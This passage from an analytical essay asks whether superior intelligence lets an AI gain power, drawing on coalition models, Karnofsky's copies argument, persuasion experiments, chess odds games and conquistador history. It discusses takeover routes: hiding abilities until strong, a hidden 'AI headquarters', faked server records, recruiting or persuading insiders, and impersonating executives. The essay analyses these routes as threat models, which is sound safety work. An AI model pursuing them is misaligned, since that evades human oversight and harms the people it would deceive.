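Each person in the model has a fixed amount of power, which everyone knows. Under majority rule, any subgroup with more than half of the total power can throw out everyone else for good, and the same rule then applies to those who remain. Nobody can make a binding promise to stop there. Those left at the end share the prize in proportion to their power. Everyone looks ahead and refuses to join a coalition whose other members would later throw them out.

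The ruling coalition is the weakest one that has more than half of the group's power and whose members have no safe way to throw each other out. People prefer the weakest such coalition because each member's share is their own power divided by the coalition's total. Two people with unequal power cannot rule together for long, because the stronger has more than half of their combined power and removes the other. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore expect three-person juntas to be more common than two-person ones.

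Suppose A, B, C and D have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 6. The total is 18, so a coalition needs more than 9 and nobody can rule alone. C and D together have 11, but D would then throw out C, so C refuses to join. B refuses to join D for the same reason, and no other pair has enough power. A, B and C together have 12. Any two of them could throw out the third, but the weaker of the two refuses because the stronger would then throw it out. The same reasoning makes the other three possible trios stable, so the members choose among the four trios according to their share of power in each.

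| Coalition | Total power | A's share | B's share | C's share | D's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 12 | 25% | 33% | 42% | 0 |
| A, B, D | 13 | 23% | 31% | 0 | 46% |
| A, C, D | 14 | 21% | 0 | 36% | 43% |
| B, C, D | 15 | 0 | 27% | 33% | 40% |

A, B and C each do best in the trio without D, and together they have enough power to form it. They exclude D because D is the strongest.

Suppose that D's power is X instead of 6. The other three have a combined power of 12, so they hold a majority and can exclude D if X is below 12. If X is above 12, D has more than half of the total and rules alone. If X is exactly 12, neither side has a majority and all four stay.

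Extra power gains D nothing while D's power stays between 5 and 12. D would do better with a power of 4.9, because A and B would then prefer D to C as a partner, and D would get 41% of the prize. Both Hobbes's point and a version of the sufficiency claim hold in this model, depending on the size of D's advantage. A coalition can exclude someone more than twice as strong as any of its members, but someone stronger than all of them combined doesn't need partners.

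The result also depends on the rule for removing people. If removal required more than two-thirds of the power, the two strongest members of any trio could remove the weakest, and neither could then remove the other. The weakest would therefore refuse to join the trio, and all four would stay.

The assumption that everyone knows everyone else's power matters even more for AI. If D had a power of 13 but the others believed it was 4.9, A and B would welcome D as a partner and then be unable to remove him. This is why Bostrom's scenario, in which a system hides its abilities until it no longer needs secrecy, is dangerous. The coalition would have to detect D's real strength while it was still below 12.

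Power also changes over time, whereas in the model it is fixed. In notes dictated in December 1922, Lenin called Leon Trotsky perhaps the most capable man on the party's Central Committee, and warned that Stalin had gathered unlimited authority as general secretary. Stalin, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev combined to push Trotsky aside, much as A, B and C do to D. Stalin then turned on his two partners with Nikolai Bukharin's help, and later removed Bukharin too. He had used his office to fill party posts with his own supporters, so his power grew while that of his allies did not. The economist Gordon Tullock, whom Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin quote in a later paper, expected juntas in general to shrink this way until one man was left.

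The model takes power as given, with no account of where it comes from or how much intelligence raises it. Someone who accepts the sufficiency claim thinks a clever enough agent can raise its X from nearly nothing to more than everyone else's combined. A sceptic can deny this and still accept the whole model.

### Copies as a coalition

An AI might not need to find partners, because it could copy itself. A reader commenting on Patel's essay adds that AIs face far fewer barriers communicating with each other than with people.

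In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) argues that copies of an AI system could defeat humanity even if none were smarter than a person. He assumes that training the first human-level system would take about 10^30 calculations, and that running it would take about 10^14 a second. The computing power used for training could run the system for 10^16 seconds, enough for about 300 million copies to work for a year each. There would be more than 100 times as many copies as active and reserve personnel in the American armed forces. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and research ways to run themselves with less computing power, so Karnofsky thinks there could soon be billions of them. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours gives a similar argument in its summary of a later interview with Karnofsky, for a world with enough hardware to run tens or hundreds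 of billions of copies.

The figure of 300 million depends heavily on how much computation each copy is assumed to need. If each needed 100 times as much, the same hardware would support only about 3 million copies, fewer than the number of workers in many countries. The copies are also only as able as people, so their power comes from their number rather than from superior intelligence. That number depends on computing hardware, a material resource.

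Estimates of how fast the number of copies could grow show the same dependence. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power is growing by about 10 times a year, which would be a factor of 10 billion over a decade. Each copy that can run today could then become 10 billion copies, more than the number of people alive. The estimate multiplies three yearly factors, about 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for growing investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms. Over ten years the investment factor alone compounds to about 9,500, but only if people keep choosing to spend more money on AI hardware.

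Karnofsky also assumes that the copies will cooperate. He asks readers to imagine that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity, and postpones the question of why they might do this. Copies with the same code can still be rivals, with equal abilities, if each wants its own survival or reward rather than an outcome in the world that would satisfy all of them whichever one achieved it.

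The coalition model shows how much shared goals matter. Among selfish agents with nearly equal power, the only stable groups under majority rule have 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on members, each size being one more than double the previous one. A thousand selfish copies would therefore shrink to a ruling group of 511 by throwing out the other 489. If the copies all had the same goal, they would count as a single agent with a thousand times the power of one copy. Genewein and colleagues consider both very large collectives of similar agents with "extreme internal cooperation" and varied specialists that organise themselves through something like a market.

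Karnofsky thinks the copies could avoid being switched off by establishing an "AI headquarters", where they could safely run servers and build equipment. Human allies might buy the site and own it on paper, so the authorities would have little reason to investigate. Or the copies might exploit flaws in a company's servers and fake the records, so that they seemed to be working for the company while using its machines for their own plans. Once the headquarters had enough weapons and human supporters, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

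Restricting AI might not prevent this. If people allowed AI to use only a small share of the world's computers, the rest would be available to any system that escaped. A single AI could break into a few servers, find a human helper and earn money to rent more servers, which might look like a small trading firm to outsiders. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". But the AI would still have to pay for its computers, keep its helper loyal and stay hidden while its opponents were stronger.

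Many companies and governments will own AI systems, and this might create a balance of power among them. Karnofsky replies that the balance would not help if the systems sided with each other against people, because the outcome would then depend on the total resources of AIs compared with those of humans. He is right if the AIs' goals are close enough for them to trust each other. Otherwise, the weaker systems face the same choice as A, B and C, and might do better by joining with people to exclude the strongest AI.

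### Allies among people

An AI could also gain power by helping some people against others. Karnofsky suggests that it could recruit allies by telling them that AIs will probably end up in charge and will treat their friends better. Some groups would have ordinary reasons to accept an AI's help, however persuasive it was, such as a government that was losing a war. Cortés, who started with a few hundred Spaniards, brought down the Aztec empire with the help of a very large number of local allies.

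In the coalition model this should not work, because a weak partner foresees that a strong one will turn on it. But real people are often less careful, as Zinoviev and Kamenev were when they allied with Stalin. Suppose that C, with a power of 5, joins D without thinking ahead. Together they need more power than A and B, who have 7 between them, and D then needs more power than C. A power of just over 5 is enough for both steps, which is less than half of the 12 that D would have to exceed if the others stayed united.

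D could also succeed with a partner who did think ahead, if D could make a promise it couldn't break. It isn't clear whether AIs would be better or worse than people at making such promises. An AI might let its partner inspect its code, but the partner would learn little, because researchers can't yet read a modern AI system's intentions from its internal workings.

### Bargaining with a stronger party

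Even if an AI became stronger than any human coalition, people might still have something it wanted. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) considers a system that is indifferent to human welfare and wants zinc, which people own, to make paperclips. He weakens humanity's position step by step and asks each time whether the system would still gain by holding back.

At first people can punish theft by fining the AI or cutting its electricity. The AI buys zinc instead of stealing it as long as punishing the theft costs people less than letting it go. Otherwise, the AI steals and nobody responds, so a patient AI could commit many thefts that are each too small to be worth punishing. Thompson also treats humanity as a single player, whereas real governments might each wait for another to bear the cost of punishment.

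Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. People can move some of their production to a rival's territory, so an AI that takes everything now will have less to take later. Finally, he removes the rivals too, leaving people trapped under one AI. That AI still has a reason to take less than everything, because people who lose everything have little incentive to produce more. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure hold on a territory would tax it moderately and let it prosper.

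The AI's choice between taxing people and taking everything depends on its patience. Let S be what it gains in the first year by taking everything, s what it gains in each later year after doing so, and T what it gains each year by taxing. If it values next year's gains at a fraction δ of this year's, it will tax as long as

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40, the AI will tax people when δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it can live indefinitely through backups. He warns that designing AIs to care only about the near future, which some researchers propose as a safety measure, could make a powerful one more predatory.

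In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing only enough for themselves, which leaves little to steal. An AI that wants more zinc has to pay for it in advance, and will do so if it is patient enough to wait for delivery. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't escape from it, and the AI is impatient.

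This argument does little to show whether intelligence leads to power, because Thompson assumes in the later cases that the AI is dominant. An AI that taxes all of humanity and can't be resisted already has the power that the sufficiency claim is about. Thompson accepts that his logic also covers an AI that enslaves people and keeps them healthy enough to work.

The argument also depends on the AI needing what people make. Thompson defends this with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if the AI were better than people at everything, its computing power would be more valuable on harder problems, so it would gain by leaving the zinc to them. But the principle doesn't guarantee that people's work would be worth more than the land and energy needed to keep them alive. Horses could still pull a plough, but tractors did it more cheaply, and the number of horses and mules in the United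 States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million by 1960.

Thompson acknowledges that an AI might not need human inputs, and suggests that people could then pay it to harm them less. They would need to offer something that it wanted and couldn't take. His formula also gives a different answer if machines can replace human workers. If the AI could use what it seized to run its own mines and factories, s might be 50 instead of 10. It would then choose to tax only if δ were at least 1.2. Since δ is always below 1, even the most patient AI would take everything.

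## Persuasion

An AI with no formal authority might still persuade people to help it. Social manipulation is one of the six abilities on Bostrom's list. In the strong version of this idea, a superintelligence could persuade almost anyone to do almost anything, so it might need only a screen and one reader to start gaining power.

Yudkowsky tried a version of this himself in 2002. He played an AI locked in a computer, and another person, typing to him in a private chat, played the guard who could let it out. The first two guards were confident they would refuse, but both let him out. He later played three more games for larger sums, winning one and losing two. Yudkowsky never published the conversations, so nobody can check how he won. Freeing an imaginary AI is also much easier than freeing a real one.

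Barak and Edelman are sceptical that superior intelligence alone makes someone persuasive. They note that being far more intelligent than a dog or a child is little help in getting the dog to give up its bone or the child to hand over a toy. The comparison is a little unfair, because adults, unlike dogs, can follow an argument, but it is a reminder that persuasion also depends on the listener. People usually get the bone by offering the dog something better or by training it for months, which takes resources or time.

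Researchers have measured how the persuasiveness of AI models changes with their size and how it compares with that of skilled people, but nobody can test a superintelligence.

### Returns to scale

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, surveyed 25,982 American adults about political issues. Some first read a message of about 200 words written by one of 24 language models or by a human researcher, while a control group read nothing. A message from a model of average size moved opinion 5.8 percentage points towards the position it argued for. The effect was about 2.9 points larger for each tenfold increase in model size. Larger models seemed to do better mainly because they more reliably wrote coherent text that stayed on topic. The largest already did this perfectly, so Hackenburg and colleagues expected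 gains from size to stop soon.

That forecast was about single messages, and conversations got past the ceiling it predicted, at least for a while. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a message it had written, and talking with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive.

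The returns to scale were still logarithmic. Across all the models, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 points (95% interval from 1.1 to 2.1), so each gain of that size required ten times as much computation as the one before.

| Increase in training computation | Extra shift in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.5 |
| 10 times | 1.6 |
| 100 times | 3.2 |
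| 1,000 times | 4.8 |
| 1,000,000 times | 9.5 |

The average effect in the experiments was 9.4 points, so doubling it through scale alone would take roughly 800,000 times the computation. This is a long extrapolation, since the models covered only four to five factors of ten in computation. Scale is also an imperfect stand-in for intelligence. Among models that companies had trained further in their own ways, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive.

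Further training affected persuasiveness more than model size did. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equally large, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, more than the expected gain from a hundredfold increase in computation. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict which of several replies would change a person's mind most. Using it to choose replies raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial model, but added only about 0.6 points to commercial models on average.

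In 2025 there was little sign of models working out which argument would move each person, as someone who holds the strong view might expect a very intelligent system to do. Giving models personal information, such as people's political leanings and the reasons for their opinions, added only about 0.4 points. Instructing models to give many facts worked better than instructing them to tell stories or appeal to moral values. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

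Many of those claims were false. Overall, 81% were rated accurate in fact-checking, but the more persuasive version of GPT-4o was accurate only 62% of the time when told to use information, against 78% with other instructions. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have helped, because telling a model to make up facts did not make it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

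### Debaters and canvassers

A shift of 10 or 15 points is hard to interpret without knowing how much a skilled person can shift opinion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with several groups of people in 18,978 text conversations. British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, talked for a median of 14 minutes with a human or an AI arguing for one side, and rated it again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

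The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another group was the top 10% of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (percentage points) |
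|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and they remained 4.1 points behind the AI in that round. When Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each human persuader separately, none beat the AI's average.

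The coached debaters matched the AI's persuasiveness only when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' reply length and speed. Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Under these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, persuasive effect rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims.

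The AI's lead therefore seems to have come from saying more in the time available, and there is little evidence that it found arguments the champions had missed. This counts somewhat against the strong view, because people can only read so much. But an AI trying to gain power by text would have no reason to type slowly, and a more intelligent one might find ways to persuade that don't depend on volume.

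### Opinions and actions

A changed survey answer does not by itself benefit the persuader, so the 2026 experiments also included a test with real money. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children. After a conversation with a canvasser or an AI, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, participants gave about 7p more after talking to a canvasser and about 21p more after talking to the AI.

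*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could persuade 14,779 British adults to take a wider range of actions, mainly signing a real petition with their name and email address. Talking to a persuasive AI, rather than having a conversation about a neutral topic, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

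But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures, and the two effects were almost uncorrelated. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. If this holds for other kinds of help, an AI that needs helpers would do better to look for people who already want something it can offer than to try to convert its opponents.

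Results also vary with the topic. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports on experiments with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The control group read cards that argued for one side. The AI did better than the cards at getting people to stake bonus money on an investment plan. It also got more people to agree to sign a petition, but not to donate to the cause, and it had no significant effect on what people did about health supplements. On public policy, telling the model to use tactics such as guilt and fear raised the share of its replies that used them from 9% to 30%, but did not make it significantly more persuasive.

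All these acts required a few minutes or a few pounds at most. None of the experiments tested whether an AI could get someone to break the law, betray an employer or risk their savings. Akbulut and colleagues note that causing real harm to participants would be unethical, so experiments are unlikely to settle the question directly.

### Repeated contact

The persuasive effect of one conversation fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their later participants after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading might not matter to an AI that needed one person to approve one payment, but an AI that needed an accomplice for a year would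 have to keep in touch.

Longer contact can make people attached to an AI without making them much more willing to follow it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, assigned 2,028 British adults to talk every weekday for four weeks with an AI whose manner the researchers set somewhere between cold and warm. At first people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the gap fell to 4 points by the twentieth session. Over the same period, people became sadder about conversations ending, especially with the warm versions. Those versions raised reported reliance on the AI, which included acting on its advice, by only 2.7 points.

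A small experiment came closer to testing whether attachment leads to compliance. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 people messaged a human and an AI for a week without knowing that one was an AI. At the end, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. About ten did so for the AI and four for the human. The two partners recommended different apps, and with so few participants, the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

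The paper's interviews with people inside romance scams provide evidence about persuading people to do costlier things. Human scammers build trust over weeks or months, and their victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. The scammers don't need exceptional intelligence, but they do need to choose their targets, and they drop people who have little money or keep expressing doubts. These cases don't show that anyone can be persuaded of anything, because they leave out the people who stopped replying.

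### A few people in the right positions

Defenders of the strong view can accept that most people are hard to persuade and reply that, to gain power, an AI may need to persuade only a few who aren't. It might need one engineer to copy a file, or one official to approve a permit. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar concern, that an AI could influence the judgement of the people who audit it.

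How much this helps depends on how many people could do what the AI wants. Suppose one person in a hundred would agree to a serious request. If 500 people could help, an AI that could ask them all would have a 99% chance of finding at least one who agrees. If only five people can help, its chance is about 5%.

Asking is also risky, because some people will report the request. If each person has a 1% chance of agreeing and a 5% chance of reporting it, the AI will get an agreement before a report only about one time in six. More intelligence could improve these odds by helping the AI choose whom to approach and make its first requests seem innocent. Organisations can worsen them by requiring two people to approve anything important. An AI that could persuade 30% of officials would persuade both only 9% of the time if they decided independently.

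Sometimes a persuader can impersonate someone with authority instead of winning an argument. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which they faked the faces and voices of senior colleagues. The employee could move the money and had good reason to obey those colleagues. An AI system with no authority of its own could use the same trick, but only until someone checked with the real colleagues.

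## Skill against material disadvantage

An AI that people catch or refuse to help may end up in open conflict with opponents who have far more resources. Its chances would depend on how far skill can make up for that disadvantage. We can measure this quite well in chess, because players have ratings and we can take pieces away from one side, but the measurements are much rougher for war.

### Chess with missing pieces

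Most chess organisations rate players with the Elo system. If a player rated R_A meets an opponent rated R_B, the player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In 2023 the journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* that the highest-ranked chess program, Stockfish, had a rating of 3545 and the best human player, Magnus Carlsen, 2839. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, the 706-point gap gives Stockfish an expected score of about 0.98 per game, so Carlsen could expect fewer than two points from 100 games.

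That forecast assumes that both sides start with all their pieces. Strong players sometimes give weaker ones "odds" by starting without a piece. The traditional count values a knight or bishop at 3 pawns, a rook at 5 and a queen at 9, so each side starts with the equivalent of 39 pawns.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, who has a rating of about 1100, describes playing Stockfish when the engine starts with fewer pieces. In an equal game, titotal's nominal chance of winning would be one in 1.3 million. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Without two bishops, Stockfish won two games out of four. Without a rook, it won about 20 in a row before titotal got a draw, and titotal needed about 30 more games to win one. titotal exchanged pieces at every opportunity. A player with an extra queen starts with 39 points of material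 against 30, a lead of 30%. Once both sides have lost their bishops and knights, the count is 27 to 18, a lead of 50%, and the engine has fewer pieces left to set traps with. titotal concluded that there will always be some deficit that no amount of intelligence can overcome.

Stockfish was a poor test of how large that deficit has to be, because it looks for the best move against an opponent who replies perfectly, and a player without a queen always loses to such an opponent. The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, another leading engine, trained versions of it to play with missing pieces against programs that imitate human players. These versions avoid exchanges and keep the position complicated until the human makes a mistake.

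Special training made a large difference. In March 2024 an ordinary Leela network with adjusted settings played without one knight against the grandmaster David Navara, who won six games, lost two and drew two. In December a specially trained network played without one knight against Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, and Liang won one game, lost six and drew seven, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). In early 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated that the engine without its queen was rated about 1800 on the chess website Lichess, where ratings run higher than official ones. By the end of that year, Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) put it between 2000 and 2700, depending on how much time the humans had, so it would almost certainly have beaten titotal.

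The table combines figures from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) with figures that Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the programs, posted in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass and others, 2025).

| Engine's missing piece | Human's time | Human opponents | Engine's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Fabiano Caruana, then world number 2 | 8.5 out of 9 |
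| Knight | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Joel Benjamin, rated 2473 | 3.5 out of 8 |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world top 50, average rating 2714 | 44.5 out of 59 |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 club players and masters, average rating 2166 | 22 out of 31 |
| Queen | 1 minute | Players rated over 3000 on Lichess | 363 out of 446 |

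Extra thinking time helps people a lot, partly because the engine moves within a second or two however long they take. At rook odds, the engine performed like a player rated 2909 against the grandmasters in fast games, but like one rated 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games, a player rated about 2400 would break even with the engine at rook odds, and one rated about 2600 at knight odds. If the rook-odds estimate is right, the Elo formula implies that the top grandmasters would score about 86% at rook odds in slow games, compared with the 25% they scored in fast ones.

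Even with hours to think, people found an extra rook hard to use. In Jerusalem, nobody beat the engine at rook odds without an accuracy score of at least 97%. This score measures how close a player's moves come to a strong engine's choices. Some players who scored 90% to 92% lost. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players, lost 14 to 2 at knight odds and was surprised to lose 9.5 to 4.5 when the engine gave him a rook instead.

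In 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to score more than half the points in 30 consecutive fast games in which the engine gave up its queen for a knight. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player and one extra second per move. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), only Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest fast players among them, came out ahead, by 20 to 14.

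Online scores probably overstate the engine's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning switch to a smaller advantage or stop, while those who keep losing play on, and that many people match the engine's speed. The Jerusalem games are better evidence because they were played in person and offered prize money.

A material advantage is also worth more to people who know how to use it. Titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that being a knight ahead makes up for about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an international master, but perhaps 50 points between average eight-year-olds, who keep losing pieces by accident. Similarly, a government with a large army might gain little from it against an opponent it could not find.

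### What chess leaves out

Some games reward skill much less than chess does. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can draw every game against any opponent, because there are few possible moves and perfect play leads to a draw. Chess becomes more like this as pieces leave the board. A reader commenting on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* had played about 15 ordinary games of chess, yet beat the engine within about 40 minutes when it started without its bishops and knights. With so few pieces left, the reader could eventually check every reply the engine might make.

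Luck also reduces the advantage that skill gives. If a coin toss decided half of all games and chess decided the rest, Stockfish's expected score against Carlsen would fall from 0.98 to about 0.74, equivalent to a rating gap of only 183 points in ordinary chess. Even a perfect player could not average more than 0.75. Small edges still add up over many games, but they cannot do so in a single decisive conflict.

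Lee thinks that chess has misled people about superintelligence. Better algorithms and more computing power can always make a chess program stronger, because both players can see the whole board and the rules never change. Inventing a technology or running an organisation depends at least as much on knowledge as on algorithms and computing power. A physics student learns quickly while catching up with Newton and Einstein, but slows down when she has to make her own discoveries. Knowledge in one field is also a poor substitute for knowledge in another, so Lee expects many AI systems with different strengths, none of them able to take over the world.

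Better programs can beat people even at games with hidden information and luck. In 2017 Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player poker over 120,000 hands. The same general models have improved at hacking, running a simulated business and persuasion, which is evidence against Lee's expectation that different AI systems will specialize in different skills. His point about knowledge is harder to answer because it concerns how quickly a system can learn things that nobody yet knows.

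Chess might also understate what intelligence can do. titotal accepts that the real world has secrets, betrayals and new inventions, which favour the cleverer side, but notes that the imbalance in resources could also be far larger than a queen. If people discovered a hostile AI early, it might face all the world's armies. One of titotal's readers replies that a superintelligence would stay hidden until it was sure to win, as in Bostrom's scenario, a strategy that chess doesn't allow because both players know a game is taking place.

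### Lanchester's laws

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for how numbers and quality trade off in battle. Suppose that army A has A soldiers and army B has B soldiers, and that each soldier puts enemies out of action at a rate of a for army A and b for army B. If everyone can fire at everyone, each army shrinks in proportion to the size of the other:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

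Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that aA² − bB² stays constant during the battle. If both sides fight to the end, the winner is the side with the larger value of effectiveness per soldier times the square of its numbers. Under this result, called the square law, an army outnumbered three to one needs nine times the effectiveness per soldier to match its opponent.

Lanchester thought that older forms of combat followed a linear law. When soldiers fight hand to hand, the larger side can use only about as many soldiers at once as the smaller side, and the rest wait. Strength is then effectiveness times numbers, so an army outnumbered three to one needs only three times the effectiveness to match its opponent.

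Strategy matters a great deal under the square law. If a small army can fight n equal parts of its enemy one after another, the effectiveness it needs to win falls by a factor of n. An army outnumbered three to one, with soldiers no better than the enemy's, would win if it could split the enemy into ten parts and fight them one at a time. Splitting the enemy makes no difference under the linear law, but an outnumbered commander can still gain by fighting in a narrow place, where the linear law applies instead of the square law. Both laws leave out surprise, morale and surrender. They also leave out accidents and bad information, which the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz called friction. *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023) describes friction defeating clever plans.

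### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that small forces with only modest advantages have sometimes conquered much larger societies, and that a small AI might do the same.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, to conquer an empire of several million people. He took the Aztec emperor hostage, defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and recruited its survivors. After the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, he returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies to fight 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors.

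Without his allies, Cortés's men would have been outnumbered by between 80 and 300 to one. Each man would have had to be at least 80 times as effective as an Aztec warrior under the linear law, which suits fighting on the narrow causeways that led to the island city, and at least 6,400 times as effective under the square law. Armour, steel swords and a few cannons could not have made that much difference. With the allies, Cortés's side was outnumbered by up to 3.7 to one, or outnumbered the Aztecs by up to 2.5 to one, depending on the estimate. At worst, each of its fighters had to be about 14 times as effective as an Aztec warrior.

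Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The emperor, Atahualpa, had just won a civil war and agreed to meet him. The Macmillan textbook *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* puts Atahualpa's nearby army at about 40,000 men. Pizarro ambushed and captured Atahualpa, and the army held back, perhaps for fear of endangering his life. Lanchester's laws don't apply to this battle because most of one side never joined it. Pizarro had gained control of the man whose orders the army obeyed, and he later found allies among Inca factions.

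Afonso de Albuquerque tried to control Indian Ocean trade for Portugal, usually with about a thousand soldiers. Kokotajlo considers him an important case because his opponents had gunpowder, sometimes had more cannons than he did, and weren't suffering from plague or civil war. Afonso took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, with help from local allies. However, he wanted to hold only ports, which a fleet could supply and defend, and he failed to take Aden in 1513.

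Many historians give much of the credit for the Spanish conquests in the Americas to allies and disease. Matthew Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that the Spaniards could not have won without them. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed Cuitláhuac, the emperor who had driven Cortés out of Tenochtitlan. One widely cited estimate puts the deaths in that epidemic at 5 to 8 million, but others are much lower, because nobody knows how many people lived in the region. An epidemic had probably also killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac a few years before Pizarro arrived, and two of his sons fought the civil war that followed.

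Kokotajlo first accepted that the lesson might hold only in times of chaos, then withdrew that caveat after reading three long histories. He thinks recruiting allies was one of the things the conquistadors did well, so the number of allies they had doesn't refute him. But his claim that there were few failures is doubtful. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida with about 300 men in 1528, and only four survived. Florida had no empire whose unhappy subjects he could lead against it.

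It is less clear whether any of this came from superior intelligence. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's weapons and training could have conquered Mexico, so he guesses that the Spanish also had an advantage in strategic and diplomatic cunning. But he attributes this cunning mainly to experience, since it would be a strange coincidence if one small part of Europe had produced so many exceptional commanders. Restall similarly argues that seizing a ruler, finding interpreters and recruiting the ruler's enemies were standard Spanish methods that earlier expeditions had developed in the Caribbean.

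Kokotajlo adds that if the conquistadors had no advantage in cunning, his conclusion is even stronger, because an AI would need less of an advantage. That follows for small forces in general, but it weakens the case that intelligence leads to power. If Cortés won because of disease and help from the Aztecs' enemies, his victory shows how vulnerable a divided empire was to a newcomer, and a dull newcomer might have done almost as well.

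The conquistadors also had more than a foothold. They arrived armed, they could claim to speak for a distant king, and more Spaniards kept coming after them. The Tlaxcalans, Cortés's main allies, had far more soldiers than he did in 1521, so under the coalition model he would have been the weak partner. The Spanish then grew stronger with each ship that arrived, while disease kept killing Tlaxcalans. The Spanish later broke their treaties with their allies.

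An AI might be able to use intelligence in place of experience, as Kokotajlo suggests, and it could begin with everything people have written about how earlier conquerors won. He imagines a war between two groups of people in which the side advised by AI systems wins and its advisers gradually become the real rulers. An AI's opponents would also learn, as the Incas did. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spanish had installed as a puppet emperor, escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake the capital.

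## Experiments, materials and permission

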